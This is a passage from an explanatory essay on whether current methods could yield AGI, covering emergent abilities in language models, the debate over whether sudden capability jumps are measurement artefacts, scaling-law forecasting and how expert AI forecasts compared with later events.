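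Part of an explanation for in-context learning came two years later. Anthropic's researchers had found a copying mechanism inside language models, and Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the training data also mattered. They trained small networks on sequences of handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared when the same characters tended to occur in clusters and many characters were rare, but not when the characters were spread evenly. Words in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, so web pages had this property even though nobody had collected them for it.

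Programming offers skeptics stronger evidence. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI had "not explicitly trained" it to do so. The team then wrote 164 new programming problems, and GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 28.8% on the first attempt. GPT-J, a much smaller model than GPT-3 whose training data was about 8% code, solved 11.4%.

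A crude version of the skill had therefore appeared by itself, but a useful version required training on code. Chen and colleagues were also surprised to find that starting from GPT-3, which had been trained on ordinary text, did not improve Codex's final score, though it helped Codex learn faster. They suggested that there was so much Python data that the head start made no difference.

### Abilities that came to light later

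Some abilities were in a model before anyone knew how to bring them out. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 that was already available to the public, adding the words "Let's think step by step" before its answer. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, its accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6%.

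The sentence didn't help with everything, and accuracy fell slightly on a test of common sense. The idea wasn't wholly new either, since Jason Wei and colleagues had already shown that models do better when the prompt contains worked examples with the reasoning written out. The model had probably learned the pattern from the many step-by-step solutions on the web. But anyone who had listed the model's abilities when it came out would have badly underestimated its arithmetic. This is a problem for the claim that general intelligence won't appear by accident, because it means that developers may not know what they have built.

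Training models to follow instructions produced a different sort of surprise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts and rank the model's attempts. More than 96% of this data was in English, but the resulting model, InstructGPT, also followed some instructions in other languages. When someone asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, plain GPT-3 produced more story assignments of the same kind, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French.

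GPT-3 had learned French from its original training data, so only the habit of doing what the prompt asks carried over from the examples. That is still generalisation, but the evidence for it is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in another language.

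Laboratories still report abilities of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" it to have these abilities, and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's previous model almost never succeeded in turning software flaws into working attacks without help.

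Outside evaluators agreed that the improvement was real. Epoch AI, a research group, called it a major advance in that last skill. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already rising fast. The institute had tracked such abilities since 2023, so the skill itself was no surprise, even if its level was. (Whether abilities like this really appear suddenly is a separate question.)

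Outsiders can't check what Anthropic says about the training because it has not published the data. The word "explicitly" also allows for training on related skills. Anthropic did train the model to be good at code, and finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary debugging. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that training on one skill can produce a high level of a closely related skill, but weaker evidence that an unrelated one would appear.

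### Crude by accident, good by design

These cases refute the claim that no ability appears without being trained for. A more careful skeptic could still argue that only crude abilities appear this way, and that AGI would need someone to notice each one and develop it. Several of these cases fit that view. GPT-3 could write simple programs although OpenAI had not set out to teach it to, and OpenAI then trained Codex on code. Researchers found that models reason better in steps, and developers then used reinforcement learning to make them reason at length. Models trained on text alone never scored well on ARC-AGI-1.

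This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it fits what the companies do. But anyone who accepts it concedes a lot. To turn these crude abilities into good ones, developers needed data, a way to score the results and a great deal of computation, but no theory of programming or reasoning. The pattern therefore doesn't support Deutsch's view that understanding has to come first.

People have tried to design common sense. In the Cyc project, Doug Lenat and his team spent decades writing down everyday knowledge as millions of logical sentences. Brooks called it a heroic effort that had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world. LLMs now answer most everyday questions of the kind Cyc was meant for, and they learned to do so mainly by predicting text.

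A laboratory could measure how far abilities spread beyond their training. It could remove everything about a skill from a model's data, train the model on the rest, and see how many examples the model needed to learn the skill. If a model trained without any chess became a decent player after reading the rules and playing a few dozen games, for instance, it would be hard to argue that each ability has to be built separately. Needing millions of games would be strong evidence for the skeptics' view.

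## Whether sudden new abilities are real or an effect of measurement

Anthropic's earlier model could almost never turn a software flaw into a working attack by itself, but its successor was good at it. The change looks sudden, but it could be the end of a gradual improvement. Which it is matters to both skeptics and their critics, because both have used sudden jumps as evidence.

### Loss falls smoothly

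Researchers noticed decades ago that a network's errors fall in a regular way as it gets more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues named such regularities scaling laws and studied what they imply for language models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that researchers now use most:

L(N, D) = e + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small training runs. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. In the best-known estimate, from 2022, α was about 0.34, so making a model ten times larger cuts the middle term to a little under half its previous value.

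Curves like this have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and developers use them to forecast the loss of an expensive training run before paying for it. But the loss is an average over every token in widely varied text. Learning to add might lower a model's loss by an amount too small to notice, so nobody can tell from the formula which abilities a model with a given loss will have.

### Scores that stay flat and then climb

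Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases where scores on a task did not follow the smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays close to chance up to a certain model size and then rises well above it.

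Arithmetic was an early example. In the GPT-3 family, the score on three-digit addition was about 1% with 6.7 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Brown and colleagues published results for all eight sizes, and it helps to compare two-digit addition with the task of removing stray characters from a word:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Removing stray characters |
|---|---|---|
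| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 67.2% |

The same models improved fairly steadily at one task and abruptly at the other.

Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law and history. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Wei and colleagues found that models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, scored over 67%.

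These thresholds vary between models. PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice its size, had scored near chance, possibly because its training data was better. Large gaps in size between models also make some improvements look more sudden than they were. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition could have been gradual over that thirteenfold increase in size.

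### Ten tokens in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

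| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, while accuracy on whole answers rises more than eightfold. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. On a 100-question test, a model in the first row would get no answers right about nine times out of ten, and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all.

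Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily with model size rather than jumping. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did slightly better than chance. With only four models, though, the steady improvement shows little more than that each larger model made fewer mistakes than the last.

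They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there involved one of two all-or-nothing measures: whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability, or whether its answer matched the correct text exactly. These are also among the most common measures in BIG-Bench, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their last experiment is more persuasive. They took image-recognition networks that improved smoothly with size and made a sudden jump appear by changing the measure, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified several handwritten digits in a row correctly.

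The formula doesn't explain everything in the GPT-3 table. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits, so one can undo the exponent by taking cube roots. The chance of getting each digit right then rises from 0.27 to 0.49 as the models grow more than fiftyfold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and from 0.49 to 0.82 when the size next doubles. The jump is smaller by this measure, but it is still there. Schaeffer and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, since they say that language models may have some emergent abilities and that their argument concerns some of those previously claimed.

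### When a smoother measure hides the jump

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They also found that the jumps remained under measures that give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that some of these measures are abrupt too. BLEU, for example, gives an answer no credit unless at least four consecutive words match.

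But a smooth measure can also mislead. On the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, they assigned more probability to both the right and the wrong answers. The two probabilities diverged only at a certain size, which was also where the scores rose sharply. The smaller models had presumably been learning what an answer looks like rather than which answer was right.

The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used as a smooth replacement, has a similar problem. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and is certain of it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores

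0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score has halved, even though neither model has any knowledge of the subject. A smooth improvement in the score may therefore come from less confident guesses rather than more knowledge.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained under a different measure. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of arithmetic word problems given once in each language. On these, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The two exams showed the same threshold when performance was measured by the probability that models gave to the correct option.

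Models of different sizes with the same loss also did about equally well, so size mattered mainly because it lowered the loss. This makes emergence easier to explain, but not predictable. A developer can forecast when a model's loss will reach 2.2, but could not have known beforehand that the new abilities would appear at that loss, and the threshold would be different with other training data.

A more practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people usually need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit in the account number makes a bank transfer fail. Raising a model's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 per token cuts its failure rate on a ten-token answer from about four in ten to one in ten. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a model, though the smooth measure is better for forecasting.

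### Luck in training

Another weakness of most scaling curves is that each point is a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, most runs either learned to add the longer numbers or failed to, with few in between. As networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

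To see why this can look like a jump, suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that at four increasing sizes the chance of success is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average score rises evenly enough:

13.5%, 30.5%, 56%, 81.5%

But a developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. The jump is real, since none of these models has only partly learned to add, but the size at which it appears is partly luck. Another developer might find it one size earlier or later. GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters could be partly of this kind.

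The two groups stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, which counts against the view that scoring alone explains sudden new abilities. Networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, so there was a true minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they reset part of an existing language model with 0.5 billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored close to zero. Copies of a model three times as large nearly always learned the format. Nobody has repeated the largest training runs often enough to know whether they vary as much.

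In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models through training, with ten runs at each of five sizes, to see what changes inside a network when it starts to succeed at a task. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, several parts of the network's attention mechanism, which controls what earlier tokens the model draws on, began focusing on the relevant tokens. When the researchers transplanted these attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy could do most of the task too.

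An artificial task shows why such learning can be abrupt. The network saw 16 random bits and had to output new ones, each set by a parity rule on three of the 16, like the rules in the discussion of van Rooij's theorem. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a network that has found two of the right three still has only a 50% chance of being correct, so partial progress barely improves its accuracy. The network's error stayed flat for long periods and then fell sharply. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

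Sudden learning of this sort is compatible with a smoothly falling overall loss. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis, due to Eric Michaud and others, that predicting text consists of many small, separate skills. If a network learns thousands of them abruptly but at different times, its overall loss will still fall smoothly.

### More than a jump in a score

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would like AI researchers to use "emergence" as physicists and biologists do. One could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, for example, but an engineer needs only a few quantities such as pressure and total mass. The fluid's behaviour is emergent because this much shorter description still predicts it. By this standard, a sudden leap in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Researchers would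 have to show that a network had formed compact internal representations that account for its success.

This demand is sensible, and researchers can meet it in some cases. For example, they could read and alter the internal board of the Othello network described earlier. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that an LLM's structure comes largely from its training data, unlike that of a crystal, which forms from simple parts following simple rules. An LLM's new abilities therefore draw on the trillions of words of human writing used to train it.

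They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but it can't use an analogy between two of them to make a third. A gifted mathematician explains more and more with a few basic ideas, which they call doing "more with less". They thought LLMs had at best shown emergent capability, and saw "little reason" to expect intelligence from training aimed at benchmarks. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency, and it likewise leaves open whether LLMs could match people at most cognitive tasks without that efficiency.

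### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If abilities grow smoothly even when scores jump, they should be predictable, but so far predicting them has been hard. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed data from two earlier projects and found that, more often than not, scores on a particular task followed no predictable law. Some jumped, some got worse before getting better, and some had no trend. Changing the training text, or even the text used to measure the loss, could change the pattern. The paper acknowledges that better methods might still help.

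One such method appeared in November 2026. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with the problem that small models score zero on hard tests, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. They gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and found that scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

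C is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, H is the size of the hint, from 0 to 1, and the βs are constants to estimate. Suppose β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 8, and that for some small model the sum in brackets is −6 without a hint. The model will get 0.2% of the problems right, which on most tests is indistinguishable from zero. Given half of the solution, the sum is −2 and it gets 12%. Given three-quarters, it gets 50%. Measurements like these, from a few small models, are enough to estimate all three constants. Training a model with 1,000 times as much computation raises C by 3, which adds 6 to the sum, so the law predicts that this model would get 50% without a hint.

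Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on a family of models, the largest of which scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They predicted that score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation and mixing in a stronger model's predictions as the hint. An ordinary scaling law gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

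That is a big improvement and the best evidence yet that some apparently sudden abilities developed gradually. But these were predictions about models that already existed. The method also needs a test with known solutions, so somebody must already have thought of the ability and written problems for it. It would not have helped anyone who, before GPT-3, had not thought to ask whether a text predictor could write programs.

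### Smooth in hindsight, surprising at the time

Schaeffer and colleagues use the word "mirage" for the sudden jump in the curve, not for the abilities themselves. In their own experiments, larger models are better at arithmetic. Stanford HAI quotes Schaeffer as saying that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but also that bigger models perform better. If abilities grow smoothly, a skeptic can't dismiss progress as an artefact of scoring, because the smooth measures record the same progress, and record it earlier. Smooth growth also removes one argument for expecting AGI to appear out of nowhere in the next large model. But an ability that grows gradually may still be unintended, so smooth growth doesn't support the no-accident claim.

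Gradual improvement can still surprise people. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones answered with a president but favoured George Washington for both questions. Only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly throughout, but a person reading the replies would have seen them change in distinct steps. Someone who had only the first half of the loss curve would not have known where on it the models would start to answer John Adams.

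Training after pre-training also makes abilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training often draws out abilities a model already had, so models that used similar amounts of computation in pre-training can differ widely in what they can do. A forecast based on pre-training alone will miss these differences.

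Experts can also misdiagnose the cause of a flat curve. One test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 struggled because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Two years later PaLM, which also reads from left to right, beat chance on the test after training with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

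## How experts' expectations compared with events

Brown and colleagues misjudged why GPT-3 failed one test. Specialists have also made much broader forecasts in surveys, expert panels and prize contests, and many are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### What researchers expected

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, when superintelligence would arrive. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows replied, 41% of those he asked. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives their answers:

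- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Superintelligence is a much higher bar than AGI, so even the 20 people who answered "never" may have thought AGI possible. The most popular answer, "more than 25 years", covers very different opinions. One respondent wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never", according to BioEdge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, chose the same answer. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had used the poll to show that experts weren't worried, although he had asked them only about dates. The 25 years end in 2041, so events have not yet contradicted the majority.

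Bostrom and Vincent Müller had run a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by some time between 2040 and 2050. Only 4.1% of 170 respondents thought the probability would never reach 50%, according to the raw figures published by PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy of AI. The lower bar probably explains part of the difference from Etzioni's 25%, but the sample, which included people from conferences devoted to AGI, may also explain part of it.

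A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues had a more representative sample. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied, as Slate Star Codex reports. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was about 120 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, and quoting only one of them hides how much the forecast depended on the wording.

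Grace's respondents also expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026 and to drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots could write such essays by about 2023, but people still drive nearly all trucks. In 2023, Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers, who expected AI to be able to do every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey the year before, which was taken before ChatGPT came out.

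In mid-2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who worked on language processing, 327 of whom had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, though the respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. Yet 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, so many researchers evidently thought that scaling was useful but insufficient.

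AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them mainly at universities and about a fifth students. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Respondents could skip topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists abilities that the accompanying report found missing, such as long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events.

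This is good evidence that most academic researchers accepted the current-methods claim in early 2025. It is not evidence for the impossibility claim, which respondents were not asked about. In the same survey, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That forecast is almost impossible to score, because today's leading models are neural networks that can write and run programs, and nobody has said how to measure how much of such a system is symbolic.

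The Forecasting Research Institute published a newer set of dates in June 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares these dates with two bolder forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expected AI to be able to take over the coding at an AI company by 2028. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

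These forecasts differ less than their dates suggest, because a machine could take over coding decades before it could do nearly all office work. The institute's panel also answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and most of the year's mathematical results. Even so, the median date has moved surprisingly little. It was 2040 to 2050 in 2013 and 2050 in 2026, although the definitions and samples differed.

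### Three AI100 reports

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that assembles an expert panel every five years to assess the field. Its three reports let readers compare what specialists wrote about general AI before, during and after the rise of language models.

AI100's first panel had 17 members, including Brooks and Etzioni. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found no sign of a "general purpose" AI and noted that each application took years of specialised research. Both statements were true at the time, and neither is a forecast. The panel went further when it wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". That sentence contrasts AI with its portrayal in films, and a race of superhuman robots is much more than an AGI, so it would be unfair to quote it as a claim that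 AGI is impossible.

In 2021, the second AI100 panel's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* described AI as "very far from human abilities" in common sense, causal understanding and analogy. It added that AI would "perhaps" never gain general intelligence "without being more tightly coupled to the physical world". The panel's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* listed mathematical discovery and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as unsolved. The panel also thought that a robust ability to generalise would "likely require" combining symbolic reasoning with statistics.

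The same panel's verdict on scaling has aged worst. In AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), it wrote that general methods such as deep learning were "running into limits" and that their recent dominance "may be coming to an end". One of its reasons was that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, which could not continue. Over five years, that pace would have multiplied the computation by

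2^(60 / 3.5) ≈ 145,000

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and the largest runs of 2025 took somewhat under 10^27, at most about 3,000 times as many. So the panel was right about the pace of growth. But that growth, together with better training, was enough to produce most of the abilities the panel had described as far off, and deep learning is more dominant than ever.

The third report, by a panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) reproduces its main findings, including that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting research towards models that reason for longer. This is milder than the headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expected progress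 to continue through better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Letting a model reason for longer also uses more computation, so this would be as much a change in how developers scale as an end to scaling.

The new warning may be correct, since the supply of good human writing is finite. But the 2021 report contained a similar warning, and five years of very fast progress followed. The 2026 panel wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be, and it listed mathematics and software development among the fields people had believed were beyond AI's reach. Wooldridge said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had become an everyday reality. This is the opposite of the 2016 finding, though a general-purpose tool need not be an AGI.

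### Forecasts that were too cautious

A prediction such as "very far" is hard to check against events. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which forecasters gave numerical predictions. One question was about MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The benchmark's creators had written that, if existing trends continued, simply making models bigger would be an impractical way to do well on it.

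The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought even that pace was surprisingly fast. On 30 June 2022, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%. Minerva was a version of the language model PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. It wrote out its reasoning, produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. With only one attempt per problem it scored about 34%, still far above the 12.7% forecast. Minerva's score depended on more than scale, but all the methods it used were refinements of existing ones.

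On the contest's other questions, the forecasters erred in both directions. They predicted a score of 57% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and the result was about 67%. But image classifiers became resistant to deliberately altered pictures more slowly than the forecasters had expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters, who were good at forecasting in general, and 80 experts on various risks debated in teams and could revise their answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. People graded the models' written proofs, whereas the challenge AI100 had described required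 a computer to check the proofs within ten minutes. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, both groups did poorly, but the experts did noticeably better, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

The most recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which an Anthropic model proved in November 2026. Days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle it in 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that.

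Under a central estimate of 2035, a proof in 2026 is unlikely but possible. If the annual chance of a proof were constant, a 50% chance over eight and a half years would mean about 8% a year and about 0.3% in any given fortnight.

Häggström discusses the suggestion that a problem solved sooner than expected may just have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, conceded this but answered that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. The suggestion is reasonable for any single problem, because the surprise could come from misjudging either the problem or the machine. It becomes less convincing with each additional problem, since mathematicians are unlikely to have overestimated the difficulty of dozens of unrelated ones.

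### Forecasts that were too bold

Optimists have been making mistaken predictions for longer. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", but by 1985 they could do hardly any of it. His earlier prediction about chess came true after forty years instead of ten. AAAI blames such over-promising for the "winters", when interest in the field and funding for it fell, and says researchers learned from them to avoid speculating about the future. This may explain some of the caution in later surveys.

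Self-driving cars are a more recent disappointment. The 2016 AI100 panel, which was cautious about general AI, wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and that city-dwellers would own fewer cars. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025. By then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving over 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in a few American cities, so the technology works. But ten years after the AI100 forecast, most people have never been in a driverless car.

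In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Software became good at finding many specific abnormalities in scans, but a program that does well at one hospital may do worse at another. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, plan examinations and deal with unusual cases. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

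The failed forecasts about cars and radiology were about what AI would do in the economy, whereas the forecasts that were too cautious mostly concerned test scores and proofs. A model can set a record on a benchmark by solving half of the problems, but a car that fails once in a thousand trips is unusable, because American drivers have a fatal crash only roughly once in 80 million miles. Inferring from a benchmark that a job is about to disappear risks repeating Hinton's mistake, and it is just as unsafe to infer from slow adoption that AI's abilities are weak.

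In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and also like the predictions that had already failed. If people say "about twenty years" in 1960, in 1980 and again in 2000, we learn very little about AI from their answer. They may choose that figure because it is soon enough to interest people but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

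The median expert on the panel predicted 2050, which was 24 years away at the time, so the forecast falls within the same range, though that doesn't make it wrong. The collected predictions came from books, articles and speeches, where bold predictions get more attention, while the panel members answered a fixed question that included a definition. Still, Armstrong and Sotala's result is a good reason to put little weight on the exact year in any of these forecasts, including the pessimistic ones.

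### When a surprise is evidence

A surprising event counts against a claim only if the event was less likely on that claim than on the alternative. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the claim is true / probability if its rival is true)

Take someone who is 90% confident in the current-methods claim, which means odds of 9 to 1. The rival view is that current methods can lead to AGI. An AI system then does something that had a 5% probability on the claim and 50% on the rival view:

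9 × 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.9

Odds of 0.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%, so a single event has turned a confident skeptic into someone who is undecided. If both views had given the event the same probability, such as 50%, the odds would have stayed at 9 to 1. This would be true even if both had given it 5% and everyone was astonished when it happened.

The failed forecasts show that progress was faster than most people expected. They count against the current-methods claim only to the extent that its holders expected such results less than their opponents did. The superforecasters and Metaculus users were not defending that claim, and many people who expected AGI soon were also surprised by the Riemann proof. Nor do the failed forecasts count against a skeptic who had said all along that LLMs would master mathematics but not everyday competence.

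The same rule applies when nothing happens. If the event in the example had a deadline and the deadline passed, the skeptic's odds would rise:

9 × 0.95 / 0.50 = 17.1

That is a probability of about 94%. People tend to leave out events that didn't happen, because these seldom make news. But someone who counts the Olympiad gold against the skeptics must also count the robotaxis that didn't arrive against those optimists whose views made robotaxis likely.

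Each new success of the same kind should count for less than the first, because a sensible skeptic who has seen one will expect more. Suppose the skeptic now gives the next one a 40% chance and someone with the rival view gives it 80%. If it happens, the odds of the skeptical view fall from 0.9 to 0.45, a probability of 31%. With the original factor of ten, they would have fallen to 0.09, or 8%. Scores on MATH and at the Olympiad probably improved for many of the same reasons, so they are not independent evidence.

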